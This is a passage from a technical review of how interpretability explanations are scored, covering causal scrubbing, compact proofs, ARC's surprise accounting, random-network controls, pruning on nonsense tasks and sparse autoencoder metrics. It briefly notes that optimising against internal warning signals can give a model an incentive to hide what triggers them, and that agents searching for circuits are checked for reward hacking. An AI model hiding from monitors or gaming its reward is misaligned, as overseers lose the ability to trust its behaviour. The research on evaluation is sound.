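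The mean ablation that Gao and colleagues used is weaker than causal scrubbing, mainly because it freezes the nodes outside the circuit and never tests what the nodes inside represent. Suppose the neuron that carries the type of quotation mark also carries the string's length, and the model uses both. The circuit would pass even though the account of that neuron is incomplete. Causal scrubbing would replace the neuron's value with one from a string that has the same type of mark but a different length, and performance would fall.

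Mean ablation also removes variation that is present in the full model. Suppose a circuit outputs +2 for a double mark and −2 for a single one, and an unrelated part of the model adds −3, 0 or +3 with equal probability. The sum has the wrong sign a third of the time, so the full model is right two-thirds of the time. Fixing the unrelated part at its mean of zero makes the circuit right every time, so it scores better than the model it is supposed to explain. Taking the unrelated part's value from random inputs instead keeps the noise, and the circuit is right two-thirds of the time, like the model. Gao and colleagues accept that mean ablation is imperfect and that full confidence in their circuits will eventually require some form of causal scrubbing.

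Redwood tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. On their scale, 100 per cent is the loss of the intact model and 0 per cent is the loss with the correct answers shuffled. They identified three attention heads and described the information each used. Descriptions of only some of the heads recovered 84 or 88 per cent of performance. The full account recovered 72 per cent, because more specific claims permit more replacements, and each replacement can expose an error in the account.

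Redwood also tested the standard explanation of induction, the mechanism by which a model that has seen "A B" predicts "B" after the next "A". In a two-layer model, this explanation recovered only 35 per cent of performance. A revised version, which let the mechanism compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and made a few other changes, recovered 86 per cent. The score thus helped the researchers find a better explanation, but some of the gain came from letting information travel along more paths, which rules out some replacements and so makes the test easier.

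The test can also miss mistakes. It can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, so an account that names the wrong one will pass. It can score an account too highly for leaving out a part that restrains another, because the mechanism may perform better without that part. The test is also slow, since in the worst case the number of calculations grows exponentially with the size of the diagram.

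Months later, a member of the team commented that his biggest regret was thinking he knew how to interpret the scores. He doubted that anyone could tell whether an explanation that recovers 50 per cent of performance is mostly right or basically wrong. He suggested using the score to search for explanations, then judging them by whether they help with a separate task, such as finding inputs that fool the model. The same precaution would suit any metric a team intends to optimise.

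### Empty and over-broad explanations

Some explanations score well because they claim very little, so a sound metric has to penalise vagueness. In the connection tests, for example, the function "always true" gets perfect recovery, and only the separate limit on coverage rules it out.

Causal scrubbing has the same weakness. A hypothesis that every part of the model matters and depends on every detail of its input permits no replacements that change anything, so it recovers 100 per cent of performance. Explanation substitution has a similar loophole, because a "description" that lists the neuron's activation on every text would predict it perfectly. Both tests therefore need a second number for the length or complexity of the explanation, and an improvement in one number should count only if it doesn't make the other too much worse.

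Published circuits can also be too broad. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* formally tests whether six published circuits preserve the model's behaviour, whether that behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. It reports that for two of the circuits, removing 20 per cent of the connections had little effect on how well the circuit matched the model. A test of sufficiency alone would miss this, because unnecessary connections rarely make a circuit less sufficient.

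A metric should also score low on a null control, a case with nothing to explain. Otherwise a high score might reflect how well the method finds patterns rather than anything the model learned. Automated scores for SAE features fail this requirement because they are not low when the SAEs are trained on networks with random weights.

### Room to improve

Optimising a metric works only if small improvements to a method change its score. A team can't use a metric to choose between two ideas if every method scores zero or close to the maximum. The faithfulness score that Arora and colleagues used is already near 1 for a circuit of 200 neurons on their agreement task, so it leaves almost no room for improvement there.

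Gao thinks the opposite danger is more common. He writes that every existing method gets "a score of precisely zero" on the strongest metrics anyone can think of, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now. He thinks they should switch to stricter metrics as methods improve, and replace any that turn out to be flawed. He doesn't think the lack of a watertight metric is the main obstacle at present. He compares this to research on AI capabilities, which has advanced quickly although nobody can define artificial general intelligence precisely.

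Gao doesn't list the metrics that give zero. Redwood's scores for single behaviours in small models were well above zero, so he presumably means even stricter tests or tests that cover whole language models. His plan is reasonable, but it requires people to keep making their own results look worse. Gao acknowledges that nobody wants to write a paper whose circuits seem no more impressive than the previous ones just because the test was harder. His solution is for the field to value rigour more.

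The history of causal scrubbing suggests that this will be difficult. In a review of the project, Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, calls the method the most reasonable metric of its kind by a large margin, but says few people have built on it. He explains that it is somewhat annoying to implement and that it makes explanations look bad, which he thinks is accurate. The poor results helped persuade Redwood to give up interpretability research. Another commenter replies that the method has had some use on very small models, and that the accepted explanation of how a network does modular arithmetic held up quite well.

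The main objection in the comments on Gao's post is to the goal that such metrics would measure. It comes from the commenter who doubts that anyone can rule out hidden structure in a large model. A supporter might retreat to a weaker goal, which is to give answers that are much better supported than those from other methods but fall short of proof. The commenter used to find this more plausible. Two discoveries about real models made it look hard in practice: other parts take over when researchers ablate one, and some attention heads work against the behaviour they belong to. Anyone who retreats this far, the commenter adds, is no longer doing anything that deserves the name "ambitious". (The commenter still wants people to pursue most of this research, as part of a mix.)

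Another commenter defends the ambitious version, arguing that other approaches find a warning signal inside a model and optimise against it, which gives the model an incentive to hide whatever triggers the signal. Understanding the mechanism would let researchers correct a problem at its source, and might be harder to evade. This commenter would call a research programme promising if it could produce useful results in ten years, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. A third commenter recommends fully understanding one-layer models before moving on to two layers and then four.

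*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes a similar objection, that as systems become more complex, faithful explanations of them become too complex to be useful to people. It replies that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems built by humans, and that biologists have not given up on understanding living things. The comparison is encouraging, but biologists have never had to show that an organism contains no unexplained mechanism. Gao himself allows that full understanding may be impossible.

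Researchers can choose a metric before settling this disagreement. If full understanding is impossible, a good metric should stop rising below its maximum, and it would be useful to know where. But if vague explanations can score well, the metric could keep rising after real understanding has stopped improving.

### Stability and comparability

A score should change little when researchers use different text or a different judge. Otherwise, optimising it will mostly select lucky measurements. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good versions of a method, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. On average, the highest-scoring version will look more than 5 points better than a typical one, so the team would adopt it and report an improvement that is only measurement error.

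The connection tests fail this requirement in places, since the results depended on the language model that wrote the predicates and, in Pythia-70M, on the slice of text. A team could keep the same judge and text while it compares methods, but it might gradually adapt to their quirks. It would also need a second judge and unseen text, both used rarely, to check whether the gains are real.

A metric should also mean the same thing in weak and strong models. Most intervention tests measure a change in loss, and Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, argues that the same change can reflect much more damage in a stronger model. Destroying 95 per cent of the circuits in GPT-2 might visibly change its predictions. In GPT-4, the surviving 5 per cent might still be enough to get many of the most common predictions roughly right. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is therefore much worse than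 a rise from 4.5 to 5.0.

Converting the loss to a percentage can make a poor approximation harder to notice. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, which rises to 12 when researchers ablate an entire layer's output and to 3 when they replace that output with an approximation. The approximation removes 9 of the 10 points that ablation added, so it scores 90 per cent. But a language model with a loss of 3 is far worse than one with a loss of 2, and the score is high only because the ablated model is much worse still.

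Bushnaq instead estimates how much computation it would take to train a model that performs only as well as the damaged one. He estimated that inserting one of the leading SAEs of the time into a language model usually reduced its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth of the original computation, and sometimes less than a hundredth. Other researchers who discussed this with him agreed about the problem but warned that converting loss to computation is often difficult, because it requires knowing how loss falls with computation for that type of model. Teams can avoid most of this difficulty by comparing only models with the same loss, as Gao and colleagues did for their 16-fold result.

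### Scoring an explanation by what it proves

Human and AI judges cause much of the instability, so some researchers have tried to do without them. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) scores an explanation by how much it helps to prove that a model performs well. Running a model on every possible input proves its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but this takes a very long time. A good explanation should make a much shorter proof possible.

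Each proof is scored on its length and its tightness. Length is the number of arithmetic operations a computer needs to carry out the proof. Tightness is the accuracy the proof guarantees divided by the model's true accuracy. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which compares ways of judging explanations, these two scores make it possible to grade the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation, whatever method produced it.

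The team tested the idea on 151 transformers with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. Each has about 8,300 parameters, based on the dimensions they give. A model receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. On average, the models are correct 99.92 per cent of the time. To do this, the head pays about 3.4 times as much attention to each number as to the number one below it, and copies what it attends to.

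The team wrote 102 kinds of proof, which use different amounts of this explanation. Four of them give an idea of the range:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the model's paths separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the explanation in detail | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The guarantees get weaker because a proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. Mean ablation replaces an unexplained part with its average, and causal scrubbing replaces it with a random value, but these proofs use the worst possible value.

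The refinement in the last row shows how knowledge of the model can tighten a guarantee. Suppose the model's margin for the right answer is the sum of two terms that depend on the same number *y*. The first term is 0 if *y* is 1 and 10 if *y* is 2, and the second is 10 if *y* is 1 and 0 if *y* is 2, so the margin is always 10. A short proof that uses the worst case of each term separately can guarantee only a margin of 0, which is useless. Someone who knows that the second term depends almost entirely on *y* can move most of it into the first term before taking the worst case, and so recover nearly the whole margin. In the real models, this step doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

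The scores also reflect how well an explanation fits different models. Several of the proofs assume that the attention scores follow a single pattern. The same type of proof gave tighter guarantees for models that were closer to this pattern, although the fit to the pattern accounted for at most 41 per cent of the variation.

This approach is very hard to extend because it assumes the worst case. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the model's matrices separately, every error was small. But they didn't know how the errors combined, so they had to assume in the proof that the errors reinforced one another, and the guarantee fell to almost nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice. If so, a good account of a larger model could still score close to zero. They suggest settling for estimates of what typically happens instead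 of guarantees.

### Estimating a model's accuracy from its weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organization that funded the work on compact proofs, takes this second route. ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. For ARC, explaining a model means estimating its accuracy by reasoning from its weights, instead of just running it on examples and counting the mistakes.

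Running a model on random inputs also gives an estimate of its accuracy, so ARC compares the two methods using the same amount of computation. If a model's accuracy is *p*, an estimate from *n* random inputs has an average squared error of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. For a model that is right 95.3 per cent of the time, 1,000 inputs give a typical error of about 0.7 percentage points. An explanation that takes as much computation as 1,000 runs should give an estimate at least that accurate.

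*Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (Jacob Hilton, June 2024) sets out a stricter score, surprise accounting, which counts how much coincidence remains after the explanation. Each check that had an even chance of failing adds one bit to the total. Any surprise left over in the model's actual accuracy is added too. ARC considers a model fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization that training used to select its weights.

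ARC has spent the most time on models that receive a sequence of numbers and must find the position of the second largest. The smallest has 10 parameters, handles two numbers and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 attempts. ARC split this model's possible inputs into six regions and showed why the model is right in each. This took 14 checks of the signs and sizes of weights, 4 checks of which of two coefficients was larger, and 2 checks that two coefficients were equal to within one part in 2¹¹. Each of the first 18 checks counts for one bit. Each of the last two counts for 11, because it was much less likely to succeed by chance. The total is 40 bits, which ARC considers plausible for the amount of optimization in training.

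A 32-parameter model that handles three numbers is right 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC's estimates roughly match random sampling, and ARC thinks it more or less understands the model, though it is less sure.

The next model has 432 parameters and handles ten numbers, and ARC has not yet fully explained it. ARC found simple formulas for 5 of its 16 neurons. One neuron, for example, roughly tracks the largest number seen up to a couple of steps earlier. The researchers used this idea to build a larger model by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time, compared with 95.3 per cent for the trained one. But most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, and small errors in the formulas matter more as the neurons get more complicated. ARC has published the model as a challenge and says that matching random sampling on most of its larger models would be a major breakthrough.

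These scores meet several of the requirements better than the others do. They cover the whole model, need no judge and give vague explanations little credit. They also provide a graded signal by applying a strict test to tiny models, whereas Gao's plan applies a lenient test to large ones. But they don't score individual neurons or connections, and they don't require an explanation that a person can follow. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but "perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

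The two kinds of score can differ widely for the same model. A survey of the 432-parameter model's neurons would find that 5 out of 16, or 31 per cent, have a clear meaning, which is respectable compared with the earlier ratings. ARC still counts it as unexplained, because the meanings of those five neurons are not enough to work out how often the model is right.

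## Control experiments that expose false positives

A null control is a case where there is nothing to find. If a method produces a finding there, a similar finding in a real case is weak evidence. Interpretability research needs such controls because a language model asked to describe a neuron will nearly always produce a description, and a search through thousands of components will usually turn up some combination that does what the researcher wants.

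### What a control can settle

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. If a researcher tests 1,000 parts of a brain with a 5 per cent false positive rate, about 50 will appear to respond even if none does.

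The paper includes a similar experiment on BERT, an older language model, with random weights. Some of its internal values correlated with whether a film review was positive or negative, and a simple classifier that read its activations had some success in telling the two apart. Correcting for the number of comparisons would deal with the correlations, but not with effects that are well above chance yet no larger than the same method finds in a random network. These effects can arise because a random network still passes on information about its input. A review with the word "dreadful" produces different activations from one without it, whatever the weights are, and a classifier can learn to use the difference. Chance is therefore too weak a standard, and the fair comparison is with the same network after its weights are randomized.

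Comparing a trained network with random ones need not take many runs. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would have a 1 in 21 chance, or just under 5 per cent, of scoring higher than all of 20 random networks.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that passing the control is only a minimal requirement. Several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well, for example when two mechanisms each suffice for a behaviour, and all of them may beat the control. A method that fails may still be right about trained networks, but its results are not evidence that it is, because it gives similar results on the control.

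### Explanation scores for networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this control on SAEs. They used five Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on the residual stream of each model in five conditions:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training began
- the trained model with every weight matrix refilled with random numbers that have the same mean and variance
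- the same, but with the trained tables that convert tokens to numbers and back left in place
- a noise control, in which the trained model receives fresh random numbers instead of each token, so the same word never looks the same twice

The experiment used 100 features drawn at random from each SAE. A version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B wrote the feature descriptions and then served as the judge in the fuzzing test. The score is the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

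The randomized networks scored about as well as the trained ones, and the detection test gave the same result. Heap and colleagues plot the averages without printing them, but they print scores for individual features of the largest model. Sixteen features from the trained network range from 0.63 to 0.99 and average 0.85. The first five from the noise control range from 0.46 to 0.57. So researchers can use the score to detect when a network's input has no structure at all, but not whether the network has learned anything.

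The result barely changed with the SAEs' dictionary size or number of active features, or when some of the experiments were repeated with ten times as much text. In the 1-billion-parameter model, even very small SAEs that reconstructed the activations much less accurately got similar explanation scores.

Heap and colleagues suspected that the features in trained and randomized networks were different in kind, so they also measured the entropy of each feature's activation over the vocabulary, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of the activation that falls on a given token. Entropy is zero for a feature active only on the token "papers" and rises as the activation spreads over more tokens. It rose from layer to layer in the trained models, which fits the idea that later layers represent more abstract concepts, but stayed low in the randomized networks.

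One feature from a randomized network is active on the fragment "lat", both in the web address of the *Los Angeles Times* and in the middle of the surname Dovlatov. Another is active on "Stark", whether in Starkville, Mississippi, or Tony Stark. The language model described this second feature as nouns for people or entities with authority over something, which is much more abstract than the feature warrants. By contrast, a feature from layer 8 of the trained model is active on words in phrases about economic development.

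Entropy and explanation scores together separate the trained networks from the randomized ones better than either does alone. In the randomized networks, features that were active on many different tokens tended to have low explanation scores. Only the trained networks had features that were active on many tokens and still matched their descriptions. In the largest model, the trained network's explanation scores seemed to fall in the later layers, where its features are most varied. A team that optimized the average score might therefore favour features that detect single tokens.

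Heap and colleagues narrowed their interpretation of their result over time. They first called the paper *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers* and suggested that SAEs offer limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. For the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, they retitled it *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* and claimed only that the scores are similar "in many settings". On this interpretation, SAEs may well find meaningful features in trained models, but a high average score does not prove that they have.

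It may seem odd that a random network has interpretable features at all. One explanation is that the structure comes from the text. Suppose a token's representation is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* lists the strengths of many concepts, nearly all of them zero, and *D* holds a direction for each concept. A random layer that multiplies *x* by *W* gives

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*.

The directions change but *z* does not, so an SAE can still find the few active concepts. This holds only approximately, because real layers are also nonlinear. Another explanation is that random layers create sparse-looking structure. In small experiments, random MLPs made even structureless input look sparser. Heap and colleagues found some evidence for both explanations and do not say which matters more in language models.

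Other researchers have mostly accepted the result but dispute how much it shows. In the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter summarizes replies from several interpretability researchers as saying that the findings are valid but partly explained by the scoring procedure. A 2023 experiment by Bricken and colleagues supports this view. When they randomized the weights of their one-layer model, its features became much less interpretable, although the drop was less clear in the automated scores.

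One could also compare the features directly, without a judge. One researcher recalled that features from two SAEs trained on the same model from different random starts had an average similarity above 0.95, while features from an SAE on a trained model and an SAE on a randomized model had a similarity below 0.3. These figures came from memory, so they are only a reason to run the test properly.

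### Random parts inside the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder holds the feature's direction. In one version they fixed the decoder at random directions, and in another they fixed the encoder at random values. In a milder version, the decoder could learn, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

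The tests used Google's Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with 73,728 features each. GPT-4o-mini described 200 randomly chosen features and then judged 100 texts for each. It was right 90 per cent of the time with the ordinary SAE and 88 per cent with the mild version.

In the mild version, however, training can still change the directions substantially. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point has a perpendicular component of 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and this component can point toward anything the SAE has learned. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 channels typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so a direction that has stayed "near" its random start can match a real concept almost 30 times better than a random direction would.

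The stricter versions did worse on several tests. With the encoder fixed, only about 30 per cent of features had explanation scores above 0.7. Ordinary SAEs of one design explained 85 per cent of the variance in the activations, while the stricter versions explained about 60 per cent. On a test of editing single facts, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language its people speak, the ordinary SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74, and one with a fixed random decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62. But the SAE with a fixed random decoder could match the ordinary one, at 70 per cent accuracy, in detecting a concept such as positive sentiment from the single best feature. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will track almost any concept by chance.

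They also trained four common SAE designs to recover known directions from artificial activations. They generated these activations, which had 100 channels, from 3,200 directions, with about 20 active at a time. Three of the designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions, and one of these found only 3. The fourth recovered 99.9 per cent. When some directions were much rarer than others, as concepts are in real text, all four explained 71 per cent of the variance, but the best recovered only 43 per cent of the directions and the others 7 to 9 per cent. The directions the SAEs recovered were mostly the most common ones.

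Like Heap and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the metrics, not of SAEs. They propose requiring new designs to beat the partly random ones by a clear margin. A similar requirement would be sensible for any survey of random components. When 60 per cent of a trained model's features have good descriptions, that figure means much less if a control reaches 50 per cent than if it reaches 5 per cent.

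Random weights make a poor control for tests based on loss. A network with random weights has a very high loss whatever researchers do to its activations, so the usual percentage of loss recovered is meaningless, as Heap and colleagues note. Tests of circuits need a control that leaves the model unchanged but makes the task meaningless.

### Pruning for a nonsense task

In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori built such a control while replicating Gao and colleagues' work. He trained models on simple English stories and pruned them on three tasks. In the easiest task, the model reads a clause such as "when Rita went outside," and must continue with "she", or "he" if the name is male.

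His replication mostly succeeded. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model for the pronoun task and for a simplified version of the task with Mary and John. On a third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable.

He then changed the right answers in the pronoun task, so that the model had to predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. No model would have learned this from stories, so there should be no circuit for it, but pruning still found one. With about 30 nodes, the pruned model had a loss below 0.05, equivalent to an accuracy of over 95 per cent. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

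The search succeeds because it has so many circuits to choose from. In a model with 10,000 nodes, there are about 3 × 10³³ ways to choose 10 of them and 4 × 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30. Even if the full model never computes the nonsense answer, some of its fragments may produce it by chance. Drori had reason to expect this, because earlier studies had found that similar searches could find subnetworks that performed well on image tasks within networks with random weights.

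The nonsense circuit probably reflects some of the model's real computation. The model has to represent the gender of names to choose pronouns, and the circuit can use that. Only the link from gender to "is" and "when" has no counterpart in what the model does. As Drori says, the difference in size is also somewhat reassuring, since the real task needed a third as many nodes. But if a real task of similar difficulty took 30 nodes, neither its size nor its loss would distinguish that circuit from an artefact. Teams could make their circuit sizes much easier to interpret by also publishing the size for a nonsense version of each task.

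### Circuits that work differently from the full model

A circuit for a real task can also get the right answers by a different mechanism from the full model's. In Drori's pronoun circuit, all the attention runs through one head. In the full model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit contains no query or key nodes for this head, so the head attends to every token equally.

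The circuit still works with equal attention because the remaining value nodes are strongly active on names and hardly active on anything else. If a name has a value of 6 and five other tokens have values of 0, the average is 1, which still carries the gender of the name. Equal attention isn't a fault in Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit, because the full model's head also averages over all tokens. But someone who read Drori's circuit as an account of the model would miss how the model finds the name.

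Some nodes also change their meaning after pruning. One node is active only on names in both models, but it is positive for male names in the full model and negative for female names in the pruned one. This change might be harmless. Suppose the node adds two signals, one that is −1 for female names and one that is +1 for every name. Male names then give +1 and female names 0. If pruning removes the second signal, male names give 0 and female names −1, so the difference between them stays the same.

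In two other examples, the mismatch between the circuit and the full model is harder to excuse. In one circuit, a node's activation at the last token depends on the gender of the first name, and the node uses this to make "him" less likely. In the full model, the node's activation at that token doesn't depend on the first name, so it can't have the same role. A node in another circuit detects questions, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence doesn't indicate whether the sentence was a question.

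Pruning a model removes most of the influences that complicate a circuit's nodes, so nodes examined in the pruned model tend to look more interpretable than they are. Researchers comparing circuit nodes with randomly drawn nodes should therefore record the activations of both groups in the full model.

Drori's last line of evidence is about new inputs. In the two-name task, the right continuation of a prompt like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" is the pronoun that matches the first name. He pruned only on prompts in which the two names had opposite genders. On those prompts, a circuit can get the right answer by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. Both methods give "him" for Leo and Mia, but for Leo and Samuel the first gives "him" and the second gives "her".

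The model with 3,072 channels was right 89 per cent of the time when the two names differed in gender and 81 per cent when they matched, so it can't have been relying only on the shortcut of choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of these 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability of almost zero on same-gender prompts, because they contained the shortcut but not the mechanism that the model must have been using.

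All 100 runs used the same search settings, so luck alone determined which circuit a researcher would have studied. Including same-gender prompts in the pruning data would rule out this shortcut, but only because Drori knew to look for it. In a less familiar task, a researcher may not know which inputs would distinguish the right explanation from the wrong one.

### How layer normalization and zero ablation help a pruned model

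Layer normalization can hide how much signal a pruned model has lost, because it divides the residual stream by its overall size before the final prediction. Suppose that in the full model, 40 nodes together contribute 40 units towards the right answer, and everything else in the stream has a size of 30 in orthogonal directions. The total size is √(40² + 30²) = 50, so the normalized signal is 40/50, or 0.8. Now suppose that pruning keeps 2 of the 40 nodes and shrinks everything else in proportion. The signal is 2, the rest is 1.5 and the total size is 2.5, so the normalized signal is still 0.8 and the two nodes appear to contribute as much as all 40 did.

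Drori found that pruning did shrink the residual stream in this way. To remove the unfair advantage this gave the pruned model, he recorded the sizes that the full model divides by and made the pruned model use the same ones. In the example, the signal from two nodes would then be 2/50, or 0.04. With this rule, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

The rule did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. On the task with two names, circuits from the larger model generalized better to same-gender prompts with the rule, but circuits from a smaller model generalized worse, which surprised him. He tuned the search settings only once for each model and task and used them for all 100 runs, so an unlucky choice may explain part of the difference. He still thinks fixing the sizes is right in principle.

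Drori's results don't transfer directly to Gao and colleagues' circuits because he used zero ablation and they used mean ablation. He chose zero ablation after early tests of both, in which it usually gave much smaller circuits at the same loss. In hindsight, he thinks mean ablation may have given more faithful circuits, although the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would have needed about 100 nodes. Zero ablation probably also makes cheating through layer normalization easier, because it removes the constant part of each node's contribution as well as the part that varies.

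Drori chose a method because it improved the score and later suspected that it had made the explanations worse. He concludes that researchers should not simply aim for smaller circuits at a lower loss, since this is likely to produce appealing but misleading explanations.

He cautions that his findings count against the pruning algorithm but are little evidence about whether training weight-sparse models is a good idea, since a sparse model might contain simple mechanisms that this algorithm fails to find. He suggests choosing a better measure of faithfulness (perhaps something like causal scrubbing, but less strict), changing the algorithm to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits than dense ones. Until someone does this, the 16-fold difference that Gao and colleagues reported shows only that small sufficient circuits are easier to find in sparse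 models, not that the models' own mechanisms are smaller.

### Ablating some of the nodes at a time

A commenter on Drori's post, who works on splitting models' weights into simpler parts, thinks the problem comes from ablating everything outside the circuit at once. In a big enough network, a search can choose which nodes to remove so that their effects cancel out and give the right answer. The commenter suspects that some recent work on neurons has the same problem, but has not checked.

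For example, suppose two nodes outside a circuit both matter. One adds 5 to the margin for the right answer and the other subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the margin unchanged, so the circuit looks complete, but removing only one moves the margin by 5 and exposes the omission. The commenter therefore proposes ablating random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit. If each node has an even chance of removal, exactly one of the pair will be removed half the time. With ten such pairs, the chance that this happens to none of them is 1 in 1,024. A circuit that contains everything relevant will pass whichever subset is removed, because the nodes outside it have no effect.

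The commenter says this also makes it unnecessary to hold the sizes used in layer normalization constant. That seems plausible, because much of the residual stream remains when only some nodes are missing, so rescaling amplifies a faint signal less.

Random subsets can miss a rare combination that does serious damage. A stronger test uses an adversary, a second search for the most harmful subset. But an adversary that can choose a different subset for each input could make even a good circuit fail the test. Suppose that 1,000 nodes outside the circuit contribute only noise, each adding or subtracting 0.1 at random on each input. Removing all of them usually changes the margin by about 3. The adversary can remove only the 500 or so nodes that help on a given input, which lowers the margin by about 50.

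The commenter's team prevents this by making the adversary choose one subset for a whole batch of inputs. A node that lowers the margin on one input by chance will probably raise it on another, so these chance effects mostly cancel out. In the example, the best single subset would lower the average margin by only about 4 with a batch of 100 inputs, and by about 0.4 with 10,000. A node that really matters affects the margin consistently, so the adversary can still use it to expose an incomplete circuit.

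The team has used random and then adversarial ablation to train its decompositions of models. The comment gives no results for weight-sparse circuits, so it is unclear how large those circuits would become under this test, or whether there would still be a circuit for the nonsense task.

### Random circuits of the same size

Another control keeps the real task and replaces the circuit with a random one of the same size. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* made this into a formal test. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) uses it to estimate how likely a circuit is to be more faithful than a random one, and repeats the sampling 10 times. If that means 10 random circuits, a circuit no better than random would still have a 1/11 (9 per cent) chance of beating them all. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each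 of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections, and all 75 rank at the top.

*MechRL* (2026), which trains AI agents to search for circuits, uses the same comparison to check for reward hacking, where an agent scores highly by exploiting flaws in its reward. It also checks whether ablating the circuit destroys the behaviour and whether the circuit contains the components that human researchers had already identified. This last check is valuable because the agents' reward had no influence on it, but it is possible only for behaviours that someone has already explained.

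Random circuits are easy to beat because information has to travel from input to output along an unbroken chain of connections. If a random set contains 1 per cent of a model's connections, the chance that a particular chain of four survives is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. Almost any circuit that a search has fitted to the task will do better. Drori's nonsense circuit would very likely beat 100 random circuits at the nonsense task, so it would have passed this control. A fair comparison needs a control that received as much searching as the circuit, and pruning on a nonsense task provides one.

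The result also depends on how researchers measure faithfulness. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small, seemingly reasonable changes to the ablation method often change the scores significantly. One of its case studies is the indirect object identification circuit (the Mary and John task).

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) makes a harder comparison, between circuits of equal size that the same automated method found for the same task. The more faithful circuit often did not behave better on new examples. In one group of circuits, it behaved worse in 24.4 per cent of pairs when the ablated parts took their values from other inputs. When those parts were set to their average values, as in Gao and colleagues' tests, the rate was 46.2 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

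## What happened when interpretability measures were optimised

The longest record of optimising metrics in interpretability comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Since 2023, researchers have tuned them to use few features at a time and to reconstruct the model's activations accurately. SAEs have clearly improved on both, but it is harder to tell how much better they have become at explaining models, because some of the tests for this are unreliable.

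### Few active features and a small error

L0 is the average number of features active on a token. The reconstruction error is ‖*x* − *x̂*‖², the squared distance between the activation *x* and the SAE's approximation *x̂*. Allowing more active features lowers the error, so there is a trade-off between the two. Suppose one token's activation is 3*d*₁ + 2*d*₂ + *d*₃, where the three directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other:

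| Active features | Approximation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3*d*₁ | 2² + 1² = 5 |
| 2 | 3*d*₁ + 2*d*₂ | 1² = 1 |
| 3 | 3*d*₁ + 2*d*₂ + *d*₃ | 0 |

Training a standard SAE minimises

reconstruction error + *λ* × (sum of the features' activations),

where *λ* is the price of sparsity. The sum stands in for L0, because a count gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Some later designs, such as TopK, simply fix the number of active features.

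A new SAE design counts as progress if it has a smaller error at the same L0. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) report in *SAEBench* that this trade-off guided most improvements to SAEs. They also describe an extreme case in which an infinitely large dictionary gives every possible activation its own feature. This dictionary would score perfectly on both measures, with zero error and only one feature active at a time, but it would only be a list of activations and would explain nothing about the model.

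### How a sparsity penalty leaves gaps in a feature

Real SAEs have a milder version of this problem, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. It happens when one concept always comes with another, as the word "short" does with the concept "starts with S".

Let *s* be the model's direction for "starts with S" and *t* its direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. On "short", the activation is *s* + *t*. An SAE could represent it in two ways:

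- One feature for *s* and one for *t*, both active at strength 1. L0 is 2 and the penalty is 2*λ*.
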